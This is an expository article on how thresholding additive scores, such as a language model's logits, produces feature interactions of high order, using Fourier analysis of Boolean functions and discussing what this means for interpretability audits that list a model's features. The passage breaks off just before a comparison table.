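# How simple scores become complex decisions when they are thresholded

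## Scores, decisions and interactions between features

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every step, the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed rule turns these graded scores into an all-or-nothing choice of one token. That choice can depend on particular combinations of features even when each score is a plain sum, in which every feature contributes the same amount regardless of which others are present.

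The mathematics of this effect predates language models and comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies functions whose inputs and outputs take two values. Its standard examples come from elections, circuits and learning theory. The effect matters to AI safety researchers because one proposal for vouching for a model is to list everything inside it that could affect its behaviour. Even when a list of the terms in a sum is fairly short, a list of the combinations that matter to a decision may be very long.

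### One next-token step

As a model reads a text, it holds a long vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token position. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a common working picture of this vector in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In this picture, a feature is a property of the input, such as being in German or being about a certain public figure, and each feature has its own direction in the vector space. The vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active.

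A linear step at the end of the network converts the vector into logits, one for each token. Each logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and since the vector is a sum over features, each active feature adds its own amount to each logit. Real networks also rescale the vector just before this step, so the additivity is approximate. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove that the effects of switching features on and off add up exactly if everything after the activation is linear apart from a constant.

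Suppose a chat model is about to open its reply with either "Sure" or "Sorry", and two features affect the choice. One is active when the request concerns a poison, and the other when it names a particular person. The score is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". It is −3 when neither feature is active, and each active feature adds 2. A question about a poison therefore scores −1, as does a question about a named neighbour, while a question about poisoning that neighbour scores +1. If the model outputs whichever token has the higher logit, it outputs "Sorry" only when both features are active.

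Each feature adds 2 to the score regardless of the other, but the poison feature changes the reply only when the request names a person.

The readout is the rule that turns scores into an outcome. With two outcomes and one score, it can be the sign of the score. With a whole vocabulary, it can be the argmax, the token with the largest logit, or a random draw from the softmax, which converts logits into probabilities. For two tokens, the first token's logit minus the second's equals the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the first token.

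### Features as on/off variables

The algebra is simplest if the variable xᵢ is +1 when feature i is present and −1 when it is absent. The score in the example then becomes x₁ + x₂ − 1. A purely additive score over n features has the form w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, so n weights and a constant specify it.

On/off variables are an idealisation. Elhage and colleagues treat activations as real numbers, so a feature can be faintly or strongly active. Ma and colleagues get a faithful two-valued version for a single prompt by taking each feature at the strength it has there and either leaving its contribution in the vector or subtracting it. The averages that follow make another simplification by treating all 2ⁿ patterns of present and absent features as equally likely. In natural text, however, most features are absent most of the time, and Elhage and colleagues point out that some, such as those for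 people of modest fame, presumably occur in fewer than one token in a million.

Researchers also disagree about what the features are. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and don't commit to any. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the network's own neurons are its interpretable parts, and that researchers misread much of the evidence for looking elsewhere. The mathematics starts from a list of features and works the same way however that list was chosen.

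### The Fourier expansion

Every function of n such variables, whether a score or a decision, has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of products of distinct variables. This is its Fourier expansion, and O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, builds the whole subject on it:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x^S

The sum runs over all subsets S of the features, x^S is the product of the variables in S, and f̂(S) is the coefficient of that product. No variable appears squared, because xᵢ² is always 1. The empty subset gives a constant equal to the average value of f. A term that multiplies k variables is an interaction of order k, so the terms of order 1 are the effects of single features. The Fourier degree is the highest order with a nonzero coefficient.

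The "Sorry" decision is the logical AND of two features. Write it as +1 for "Sorry" and −1 for "Sure":

| Poison, x₁ | Named person, x₂ | Score, x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

To find the expansion, start from the product ((1 + x₁)/2) · ((1 + x₂)/2), which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the decision:

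AND(x₁, x₂) = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂

There is also a direct formula for any one coefficient: multiply f(x) by x^S and average over all inputs. For the pair {1, 2} the four products, in the order of the table, are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and their average is ½. (Anyone checking this against O'Donnell should know that the book usually lets −1 stand for "true", which moves the minus signs around.)

So the score has Fourier degree 1, but the decision has Fourier degree 2 because taking the sign introduces the term ½x₁x₂.

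Squaring the coefficients makes them easier to compare. The weight at degree k, written Wₖ, is the sum of the squared coefficients of all interactions of order k. By Parseval's theorem, the weights over all degrees add up to the average of f(x)², which is always 1 for a decision with values ±1. For example, AND on two variables has weight ¼ at degree 0, ½ at degree 1 and ¼ at degree 2.

A decision can have high degree even when its high-order interactions carry almost no weight. AND on n variables has degree n (Bun, 2022, *Spectral Concentration and Learning*), but it is almost constant because a random input hardly ever has every feature present. For n = 20, all 1,048,576 coefficients are nonzero. Apart from the constant, each is about two millionths in size, and together they carry less than one part in 200,000 of the total weight. Whether a decision has high-order interactions therefore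 depends on whether tiny ones count.

### Interactions that arise before the readout

Thresholding is only one source of interactions between features, because a network's layers are also nonlinear. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to split an activation into a short list of active features. Its method lets the features multiply as well as add. One learned product combines a feature for "coffee" with a feature for "star" and picks out contexts about Starbucks, which neither feature would indicate alone.

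Ma and colleagues measured how far real logits depart from a plain sum in three language models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, on six simple behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject or recalling a fact. For each prompt they selected the 16 most active features. Each feature can be present or absent, which gives 65,536 combinations. They sampled 384 of these and recorded the logit or difference of logits that each produced. They used 256 of the samples to fit two models, an additive one with 17 coefficients and one that also includes pairs of features, with 137, and tested both on the other 128.

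Their measure, the residual, is the share of the variation that the additive model fails to explain. When every feature is present with probability one half, this is the weight at degrees 2 and above divided by the weight at degrees 1 and above. An additive score gives 0, and the two-variable AND decision gives one third. In a late layer of each model, the median over prompts lay between 0.015 and 0.082 across the 18 pairings of model and behaviour, so at the median, individual features account for more than nine tenths of the variation in these logits. Earlier layers, which have more of the network after them, usually give larger residuals. For a name-copying task in Mistral-7B, the residual falls from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24.

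In their one experiment on decisions, the same researchers added 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B in various combinations and recorded its accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions, taking the option with the highest logit as the model's answer. The additive model left 0.64 of the variation unexplained, and adding pairwise interactions reduced that only to 0.39. The argmax may not explain the whole jump, because the set-up changed too. The steering directions entered at 16 different layers, from the 12th to the 30th, so they could interact before the readout. The analysis of plain additive scores removes this ambiguity, because any interaction in the decision must then come from the readout.

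### Total influence and noise sensitivity

A list of Fourier weights is abstract, and two quantities translate it into behaviour. The first is total influence, also called average sensitivity. Take an input at random and count the features whose flip, one at a time with the rest held fixed, would change the decision. The total influence I(f) is the average of that count:

I(f) = Σᵢ Pr[flipping xᵢ changes f(x)] = Σₖ k · Wₖ

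The second equality holds because an interaction of order k contains k variables and changes sign when any one of them flips, so the sum counts its weight k times. For two-variable AND, the four rows of the table have 2, 1, 1 and 0 features whose flip changes the output, for an average of 1. The weights give the same value, 1 · ½ + 2 · ¼ = 1.

Noise sensitivity deals with many small disturbances at once. Flip each feature independently with probability δ, and ask how likely the decision is to change:

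NS(δ) = ½ Σₖ (1 − (1 − 2δ)^k) · Wₖ

The factor (1 − 2δ)^k is the average agreement between a product of k variables before and after the flips. Each variable contributes a factor of 1 − 2δ, so the agreement falls quickly as k grows. For very small δ, the noise sensitivity is close to δ times the total influence.

Copying a single feature and taking the parity of all the features are at opposite ends of the range. The decision f(x) = x₁ copies a single feature and has all its weight at degree 1. Its total influence is 1 and its noise sensitivity is δ. A constant decision has lower values of both, but O'Donnell shows that among decisions that are +1 on exactly half of all inputs, none has a lower value of either than the single feature or its negation. Parity is the product x₁x₂…xₙ, which is +1 when the number of absent features is even. Its expansion is that one term, so all its weight is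 at degree n. Flipping any single feature changes it on every input, so its total influence is n, the largest value possible.

If each of 100 features has a 1% chance of flipping, the single-feature decision changes 1% of the time, while parity changes about 43% of the time, close to the 50% of a coin toss. AND on 20 variables also has the maximum possible degree, but its total influence is about 0.00004 because its high-order coefficients are so small.

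### Enumerative safety and the number of combinations

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. Testing alone cannot provide this confidence because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. They suggested identifying and examining every feature in the network, an approach now known as enumerative safety. A complete list would let an auditor make statements that begin with "no feature in this model", and might reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. They also noted that a model that understands the world has to represent deception in order to recognise it. The useful claim would therefore be that deception features play no part in certain internal mechanisms, rather than that the model has no such features.

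Olah (2023) returns to the proposal in *Interpretability Dreams*, saying that a complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over", but calls it vague and highly speculative. The essay also explains that the space of possible activations grows exponentially with its dimension, so nobody can inspect it point by point. Features are meant to solve this by splitting the space into parts that people can reason about independently. Olah worries that there may still be too many features to understand, and hopes that they fall into organised families.

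If features interact, examining each one independently may not be enough. An auditor who examined the poison feature alone, and then the named-person feature alone, would find that neither makes the model refuse, although the two together do. The auditor would therefore have to examine pairs of features too, and perhaps triples.

A million features is a reasonable number, since the autoencoders that Ma and colleagues used for Llama-3.1 8B contain millions. There are n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)/k! ways to choose k features from n, and the last column below assumes an automated checker that tests a million combinations a second.

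| Combinations | Number among 1,000,000 features | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 1,000,000 | 1 second |
| Pairs | about 500 billion | 6 days |
| Triples | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5,300 years |
| Quadruples | about 4.2 × 10²² | 1.3 billion years |

With a million features, each further order of interaction multiplies the work by hundreds of thousands. The total number of subsets, 2 to the power of a million, has 301,030 digits.

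These counts are upper limits. Most pairs of features rarely or never occur together, and most coefficients may be negligible. For logits, some evidence suggests that pairs are the right terms to examine next. When Ma and colleagues replaced the pair terms in their models with an equal number of randomly chosen triples, predictions typically got worse in each of the 18 settings. But an auditor who skips the triples needs a reason to believe that they are harmless, and any guarantee depends on that reason being sound.

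Two prominent research teams have since moved away from complete decomposition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can work on directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift at Anthropic towards safety work that should produce results within 18 months. The arithmetic still applies to any guarantee that rests on a complete list.

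Much then depends on what the list has to contain. If the logits were purely additive, an auditor could write down a score over a million features with a million weights and a constant, and a computer could run through them in a second. But people outside the model see only the decision, which can contain interactions that the score lacks, as in the AND example. The high-order terms in that example were too small to matter much, but that may have been luck. If a purely additive score over n features needs only n weights and a constant, how many numbers does it take to describe the decision made from it?

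## Majority, a plain sum whose sign has interactions of every odd order

The decision's Fourier expansion can contain half of all 2ⁿ possible terms. The standard example is majority, the sign of x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, where n is odd so that ties cannot occur. Majority is +1 when more than half of the features are present. The score is a plain sum in which every weight is 1 and the constant is 0, so it has no interactions.

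### Three features and five

Suppose that three features each push a model's reply towards "Sorry" by the same amount, and that the model outputs "Sorry" when at least two of them are present. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is then ±1 or ±3, whereas the decision is always ±1. Half the sum has the right sign but the wrong size: it is ½ too small when the features split two to one, and ½ too large when all three agree. The product x₁x₂x₃ has the opposite sign to the sum when the features split and the same sign when they agree, so subtracting half of it corrects both errors:

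Maj₃(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

If the first two features are present and the third is absent, the sum is 1 and the product is −1, which gives ½ + ½ = 1. If all three are present, the result is 3/2 − ½ = 1. Each of the four coefficients has size ½, so three quarters of the weight is at order 1 and one quarter at order 3.

Ivanisvili and Xie (2025), in *Counterexample to majority optimality in NICD with erasures*, write out the expansion for five features:

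Maj₅(x) = ⅜ Σ xᵢ − ⅛ Σ xᵢxⱼxₖ + ⅜ x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅

The first sum runs over the five features and the second over the ten triples. The coefficient ⅜ on each single feature is the probability that the feature is decisive, which happens when the other four split evenly, in 6 of 16 cases. Bun (2022) proves in *Central Limit Theorem and Majority* that this coefficient and this probability are equal for every monotone decision, one that never switches from +1 to −1 when an absent feature becomes present. Squaring the coefficients gives weights of 5 · 9/64 = 45/64 at order 1, 10 · 1/64 = 10/64 at order 3 and 9/64 at order 5.

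The product of all five features has as large a coefficient as any single feature. The same happens for every odd n, as the formula that O'Donnell derives for a set S of k features, with k odd, makes clear:

f̂(S) = (−1)^((k−1)/2) · [C((n−1)/2, (k−1)/2) / C(n−1, k−1)] · C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bracket equals 1 both for a single feature and for the product of all n. It is never zero, so the expansion has 2^(n−1) terms: 4 for three features, 16 for five and more than a million for 21.

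### Why the even orders are missing

Switching every feature between present and absent reverses the sign of the sum and therefore the decision, but it doesn't change the product of an even number of variables. The coefficient of such a product is the average of the decision times the product over all inputs. Each input cancels with its opposite in that average, so the coefficient is zero.

The cancellation depends on a threshold of zero. With the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, the decision is +1 only when all three features are present, and its expansion is

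−¾ + ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + ¼(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + ¼x₁x₂x₃

Biswas and Sarkar (2022), in *On The “Majority is Least stable” Conjecture*, searched by computer through a class that includes every threshold decision on three features. They found only six possible patterns of weights. Three belong to constants, single features and majority, and have no weight on pairs (order 2). The other three need a nonzero threshold and have 3/16, 1/4 and 3/16 of their weight on pairs.

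### The arcsine formula

For large n, the easiest way to find the weights is from the decision's noise stability. Let y be a copy of the input x in which each feature flips independently with probability δ, and let ρ = 1 − 2δ. The noise stability is the average of f(x)f(y), which equals Σ ρ^k · Wₖ, so the weights are the coefficients of its power series in ρ.

To derive this function for majority, Bun first divides the sum of the features by √n, for both x and y. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The two scaled sums therefore behave like a pair of normal variables with correlation ρ.

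The second step is geometric. Such a pair has the same distribution as the projections of one random vector in the plane onto two fixed unit vectors, with an angle θ between them whose cosine is ρ. The projections have different signs when the random vector makes an acute angle with one of the unit vectors and an obtuse angle with the other. Since every direction is equally likely, the probability of this is θ/π. The noise sensitivity of majority thus tends to arccos(ρ)/π, and its noise stability tends to

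1 − (2/π) arccos ρ = (2/π) arcsin ρ = (2/π)(ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + …)

The limiting weights are 2/π at order 1, 1/(3π) at order 3 and 3/(20π) at order 5.

| Order | Three features | Five features | Limit for many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.703 | 0.637 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.106 |
| 5 | – | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| 7 and above | – | – | 0.210 |

O'Donnell confirms these limits from the exact formula and shows that the weight at order k exceeds its limit by a factor of at most 1 + 2k/n when k is below n/2. For a million features and order 25, the excess is at most 0.005%.

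So a little over a third of the weight is in interactions, all of which come from the readout. Majority over many features scores 0.36 on Ma and colleagues' residual measure, several times their medians for late-layer logits.

The formula also implies that if each feature has a 1% chance of flipping, the majority decision changes about 6.4% of the time, over six times as often as a decision that copies a single feature. The total influence, which is the average number of single flips that would change the decision, is about √(2n/π), or roughly 800 for a million features. All of these flips occur on the 0.2% of inputs where the features split as evenly as an odd number can. On each of those inputs, about half a million single flips would change the decision.

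A small shift in the threshold changes the weights considerably. The sum of a million features has a standard deviation of 1,000. Suppose the decision is +1 only when the sum exceeds 1,000, so that more than 500,500 features must be present instead of more than 500,000. The decision is then +1 on about 16% of inputs. The same normal approximation puts 0.47 of the weight on the constant, 0.23 on order 1, 0.12 on pairs and the remaining 0.18 on higher orders.

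### How long the list would be

Majority's weights decline slowly with the order. O'Donnell shows that the total above order k is about (2/π)^(3/2)/√k, or 0.51/√k, so halving the omitted weight requires interactions of about four times the order. The table gives the cost for a million features. (Strictly the number must be odd, but one feature more or less makes no visible difference.)

| Highest order on the list | Weight left out | Terms on the list |
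|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 26% | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 21% | about 8.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 25 | 10% | about 10¹²⁵ |
| 103 | 5% | about 10⁴⁵⁴ |

To capture at least 90% of the weight, an auditor needs interactions up to order 25, which means about 10¹²⁵ terms. The score behind the same decision has a million weights. Keeping only the largest terms wouldn't reduce the number of terms much, because all coefficients of the same order are equal. Capturing half the weight at order 25 would take half the terms at that order.

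These counts apply only when the listed terms must add up to the decision itself. If the sign of the sum can be taken at the end, the first-order terms are enough, because their sign is the majority.

Majority also has a much shorter description than its list of terms. Its coefficients depend only on the order, so one formula gives all of them, and "more than half of the features are present" describes the decision completely. That shortcut comes from symmetry, and a sum with unequal weights generally lacks it. Ivanisvili and Xie give a small example in checking a counterexample that the language model GPT-5 Pro had found to a conjecture about majority. Up to relabelling, it is the sign of 3a + 3b + c + d + e. The two heavy features settle the outcome when they agree, and the majority of the other three settles it when they don't:

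½(a + b) + ¼(1 − ab)(c + d + e − cde)

When this is multiplied out, the heavy features have coefficients of ½ and the light ones have coefficients of ¼. Four of the ten triples have a coefficient of −¼, and the other six have a coefficient of zero. The order of a term no longer determines its coefficient, and with a million different weights there may be no pattern to exploit.

Unequal weights don't reduce the number of terms either. O'Donnell extends the arcsine formula to every sum with a threshold of zero in which no weight is large compared with the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Such a decision has nearly the same weight at each order as majority, so a sum that includes interactions up to order 25 still has about 10¹²⁵ possible terms, and their coefficients now have many different sizes.

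A threshold decision still has a short description, because by Chow's theorem its constant and n first-order coefficients distinguish it from every other decision. Let f be the sign of an additive score ℓ that is never zero, and let g be any decision with the same n + 1 coefficients. On every input, f · ℓ = |ℓ|, which is at least g · ℓ. Since ℓ has no terms above order 1, the averages of f · ℓ and g · ℓ depend only on the coefficients that f and g share. The averages are therefore equal, so f and g must agree on every input. These n + 1 numbers thus determine all the higher-order coefficients, and the list of coefficients is long only because it expresses a threshold as a sum of products.

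### Any decision that uses many features has high degree

Like majority, many other ±1 decisions have a high degree. Nisan and Szegedy (1994) showed in *On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials* that a ±1 decision of Fourier degree d can depend on only a limited number of features, at most d · 2^(d−1) in the usual form of the bound.

*A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables* (Wellens, 2019) gives the proof in a few lines, using the influence of each feature, which is the probability that flipping it changes the decision. The influences add up to the total influence, Σ k · Wₖ, which is at most d because no order exceeds d. For any relevant feature, the decision with that feature present minus the decision with it absent is a function of the other features that has degree at most d − 1 and is not zero everywhere. A function of degree m that is not zero everywhere is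 nonzero on at least a fraction 1/2^m of inputs, and the AND of m features is nonzero on exactly that fraction. Each relevant feature therefore has an influence of at least 1/2^(d−1), and since the influences add up to at most d, there are at most d · 2^(d−1) relevant features.

For d = 1, the bound is one feature. A decision without interactions therefore copies one feature, reverses it or never changes, so if the sign of a sum depends on two or more features, it must contain an interaction. For d = 2, the bound is four features. If a decision depends on five or more, an auditor who checks nothing larger than pairs will miss at least one interaction among three or more features.

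Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, removed the factor d from the bound, proving that a decision of degree d depends on at most 6.614 · 2^d features. They also constructed decisions of degree d that depend on 3 · 2^(d−1) − 2 features, so the best possible bound grows as 2^d and only the constant remains open. Wellens (2020), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, lowered the constant in the upper bound to 4.394. For features with more than two levels, such as absent, weak and strong, Valyuzhenich (2026), in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*, proves a similar limit, which is 2.854 · 3^d for three levels.

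The 4.394 bound implies that a decision that depends on a million on/off features has degree at least 18, and the construction of Chiarelli and colleagues reaches that many features at degree 20. The sign of an additive score becomes monotone if we swap presence and absence for every feature with a negative weight. For monotone decisions, Wellens gives a stricter limit of 1.325 · 2^d on the number of features, so the sign of an additive score that depends on a million features has degree at least 20.

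A minimum of 20 is far below majority's degree of n. Decision trees show why the general bound can't be much higher. A decision tree tests one feature, and that feature's value determines which one it tests next. A tree with 20 steps can involve 2²⁰ − 1 features, just over a million, but it tests only 20 of them on any one input. Its degree is at most 20 because each path through the tree corresponds to a product of at most 20 factors.

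Since degree counts even negligible coefficients, these bounds don't show how much weight the interactions have. O'Donnell proves that if every first-order coefficient is small, the weight at order 1 is at most slightly above 2/π (the 2/π theorem). This holds for all ±1 decisions, whatever kind of score they come from. Majority therefore has about as little weight outside order 1 as a decision can have without relying noticeably on any single feature.

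*AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) restates two theorems, one by Bourgain and one by Kindler and Safra, that extend this to higher orders. Roughly, in Bourgain's version, a decision with much less than ε/√k of its weight at order k and above agrees on all but a fraction ε of inputs with a decision that depends on at most (k/ε)^(Ck) features, where C is a constant. Kindler and Safra's version requires the high-order weight to be smaller still, by a factor that depends on k, but its limit on the number of features doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

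Majority's tail of 0.51/√k narrowly fails Bourgain's condition, and no decision that depends on only a few features closely approximates majority. *Invariance principle on the slice* (2015) quotes a cleaner result for inputs that are normal variables instead of on/off features. Every ±1 function of such inputs has a tail above order k of at least a constant times its variance, divided by √k. Majority's tail shrinks at exactly this rate.

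The theorem for on/off features is little practical help at the size of a language model. Even if C were only 1, the limit for k = 5 and ε = 0.1 would be more than 300 million features, so it would not constrain a model with a million features.

### Sums that a few features dominate

If one weight is larger than all the others combined, the decision is simpler than the score. The sign of 4x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is always x₁, so the other three terms have no effect on the decision.

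A feature can dominate in practice with much less than that. Suppose one of a million features has weight 3,000 and the others have weight 1, with a threshold of zero. The heavy feature has only 0.3% of the total weight in the score, but the others mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 1,000. They overturn the heavy feature only when their sum is more than three standard deviations in the opposite direction, which happens on about 0.13% of inputs. More than 99% of the decision's Fourier weight is therefore on the heavy feature. The decision still depends on all million features, so its degree is at least 20, but its interactions hardly matter on random inputs.

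Diakonikolas, Jaiswal and colleagues (2012), in *On the Distribution of the Fourier Spectrum of Halfspaces*, show that additive scores allow little between these two kinds of behaviour. They sort the weights from largest to smallest and find the first point at which no remaining weight is large compared with the rest. If that point comes at the start, the sum is approximately normal and the decision is either nearly constant or about as sensitive to noise as majority. If it comes very late, the largest weights almost always determine the sign by themselves. If it falls in between, they fix the values of the features with the largest weights, and the decision on the remaining features is again either nearly constant or similar to majority.

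A threshold decision that is clearly less sensitive to noise than majority must therefore be close to one that depends on few features. At noise rate δ, the number of features grows roughly as 1/δ², while under Bourgain's theorem, which covers arbitrary decisions, it can grow exponentially in 1/δ.

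## How much high-order weight a low-degree score can produce

Majority over many features has about 0.51/√k of its weight above order k. Other additive scores can't produce much more, because the weight at order k and above is at most about 1.8/√k for any feature weights and threshold. A similar limit, multiplied by the score's degree, holds for scores that already contain interactions. That limit took more than thirty years to prove, and the proof came from an AI system. Both limits come from bounds on noise sensitivity, since a decision that rarely changes when a few features flip can't have much weight at high orders.

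### Peres's theorem

Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm showed in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* (1999) that every additive score produces a stable decision. If each feature flips with probability δ, the sign of the sum changes with probability at most a constant times δ^(1/4). They asked for the best possible exponent. Peres's *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* proves that it is 1/2. The decision changes with probability at most 2√δ for any number of features, any weights and any threshold.

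The first step is to show that no additive score can produce a higher total influence than majority's, which is about √(2n/π). Swapping presence and absence wherever a weight is negative makes the decision monotone, so each feature's influence equals its first-order coefficient, and the total influence is the average of f(x) · (x₁ + … + xₙ). Since f(x) is always ±1, this average is largest when f(x) has the same sign as the sum on every input, which makes f the majority.

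That limit grows with the number of features, n. Peres removes this dependence by grouping the features into random blocks. Here is an outline of the proof for δ = 1/m.

1. Draw a random input and assign each feature at random to one of m blocks.
2. Pick one block at random and flip every feature in it. Each feature then flips with probability 1/m, independently of the others, which is exactly the noise in the definition of noise sensitivity.
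3. Hold the pattern inside each block fixed and give the block a single variable, which is +1 if the block stays as it is and −1 if all its features flip. Flipping a block reverses the sign of its contribution to the score. The score is therefore additive in the m block variables, and the decision is a linear threshold function of them.
4. Flipping one random block changes this decision with a probability equal to its total influence divided by m. The total influence of a threshold decision on m variables is at most about √(2m/π), so the probability is at most about √(2/π) · √δ, or 0.80√δ.

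With δ = 1%, a million features fall into 100 blocks of about 10,000 each. A threshold decision on 100 variables has a total influence of at most 7.96, so the original decision changes at most 8.0% of the time. For majority the figure is 6.4%. If 1/δ isn't a whole number, rounding δ up to the next 1/m weakens the bound only slightly, and Peres's simpler constant of 2 is large enough to cover this rounding and scores that land exactly on the threshold.

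For small δ, Peres's bound exceeds majority's noise sensitivity by a factor of less than 1.26. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm conjectured that majority is the worst case. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives the exact statement that, for odd n, no threshold decision is less stable than majority at any noise rate. Jain found a counterexample in 2017, which Biswas and Sarkar cite. The sign of 3a + 3b + c + d + e, which Ivanisvili and Xie analysed, also refutes the exact statement. Its first-order weight is 0.688, compared with 0.703 for majority on five features. When δ is close to ½, stability depends almost entirely on first-order weight, so this function is slightly less stable than majority.

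Since noise sensitivity is a weighted sum of the Wₖ, a bound on it also limits the weight at high orders. At δ = 1/(2k), every interaction of order k or higher contributes at least 0.316 of its weight to the noise sensitivity, so the total weight at those orders is at most 3.2 times the noise sensitivity. The bound on noise sensitivity then gives the limit of about 1.8/√k. An auditor who knew only that a score was additive would need interactions up to about order 320 to be sure of capturing 90% of the weight, although order 25 is enough for majority itself.

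### At least half of the weight is at orders 0 and 1

Gotsman and Linial observed in 1994 that a decision made from an additive score has at least half of its weight on the constant (W₀) and the single features (W₁). If the threshold is zero, the decision f is the sign of the score ℓ, so f(x) · ℓ(x) = |ℓ(x)| on every input. The average of |ℓ| therefore equals Σ wᵢ f̂(i), where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and f̂(i) its first-order coefficient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √W₁ · √(Σ wᵢ²). Khintchine's inequality, a classical result on sums of random signs, shows that the average of |ℓ| is at least √(Σ wᵢ²)/√2, so W₁ ≥ ½. If the threshold is not zero, the score's constant term acts like the weight of one more feature, and the same argument gives W₀ + W₁ ≥ ½.

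Khintchine's inequality is an equality only when two features have equal weights and all others have weight zero. That score is zero half of the time, which leaves its sign undefined, so no actual decision reaches the bound. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012), in *A robust Khintchine inequality, and algorithms for computing optimal constants*, used this gap to make the first improvement on ½, by showing that the average of |ℓ| rises in proportion to the weights' distance from the extreme case. Fang and Wang (2026), in *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound*, raised the constant to 0.551. Based on majority, the true value is conjectured to be 2/π, or 0.637, but this remains open.

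The 2/π theorem puts an upper limit on the weight at order 1 when every first-order coefficient is small. For decisions that are +1 on half of all inputs, *On Average Distance, Level-1 Fourier Weight, and Chang's Lemma* (2025) reports that this weight exceeds 2/π by at most a constant times the square of the largest first-order coefficient. In a majority vote of a million features, that square is less than one millionth.

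Thresholding an additive score therefore puts at most 45% of the decision's weight into interactions. This bound is less reassuring for rare outcomes because the constant counts towards the other 55%. For example, AND on 20 features has nearly all of its weight on the constant. Single features account for only 0.002% of the remaining weight, which describes when the decision changes, and interactions account for the rest. An auditor who worries about a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million learns almost nothing from the bound.

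Peres's theorem has the same weakness. If an outcome occurs on a fraction p of inputs, noise can change the decision at most 2p of the time, because the outcome must be present either before or after the change. For a rare outcome, 2p is far below the theorem's bound of 2√δ at any realistic noise rate δ.

### The Gotsman–Linial conjecture

Logits are not exactly additive, and a score that includes pairs of features has degree 2. How much more sensitive can its sign be?

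Majority changes at one point, when the number of present features passes n/2, but a score of degree d can produce a decision that changes at d points. If S is the sum of the features, the product (S − c₁)(S − c₂)…(S − c_d) has degree d and changes sign at each cⱼ. When the cⱼ are next to one another in the middle of the range, the decision alternates between +1 and −1 across that stretch each time the number of present features goes up by one. Each change adds about as much total influence as majority has, so the total is about 0.8d√n as long as d is much smaller than √n.

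Gotsman and Linial conjectured in 1994 that no score of degree d can do better. They proved it for d = 1, where it follows from the comparison with majority. For higher degrees, nobody had a useful bound for about fifteen years.

The first came from *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (Diakonikolas, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2009), and Harsha and colleagues independently obtained very similar results at the same time. The proof starts with normally distributed features. A small disturbance changes the decision only if the score was close to zero or the disturbance changed the score a lot, and both are unlikely for a polynomial of low degree. On/off features behave similarly if none of them has much influence on the score. If some do, the proof fixes the most influential ones at random values and repeats the argument on the rest. One resulting bound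 on total influence is n^(1 − 1/(4d+2)) · log n, multiplied by a constant that depends on d. A second bound, 2n^(1 − 1/2^d), has a different proof and is better for degrees up to 4. In both, the exponent approaches 1 as the degree rises, and a bound with exponent 1 would be uninformative because total influence can't exceed n.

Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, lowered the exponent to ½ for every fixed degree. The proof divides the features into b blocks and sums the total influence within each block, with the features outside the block fixed at random values. On average, in all but about √b of the blocks, the score varies so little relative to its mean that its sign rarely changes. The total influence over n features is then at most about √b times the largest possible value over n/b features, and repeating the step gives √n. Each repetition also introduces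 an extra factor, so the final bound is √n multiplied by a power of log n whose exponent grows with d, and by a factor that depends only on d.

Chapman (2018), in *The Gotsman-Linial Conjecture is False*, refuted the conjecture's claim about the exact worst case for almost all d and almost all n, and confirmed it in many of the remaining cases. The alternating decision could still be the worst up to a constant factor. In January 2026, Kothari, Kovacs-Deak and colleagues (2026), in *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree*, still described a bound of a constant times d√n as a long-standing conjecture.

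OpenAI proved it on September 25, 2026, in *Average sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the paper among 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased internal model produced. *Estimates for the Boolean Surface Area of Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Chang, Slote and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proof bounds the total influence by 8d√n. For a million features, the bounds with explicit constants compare as follows.

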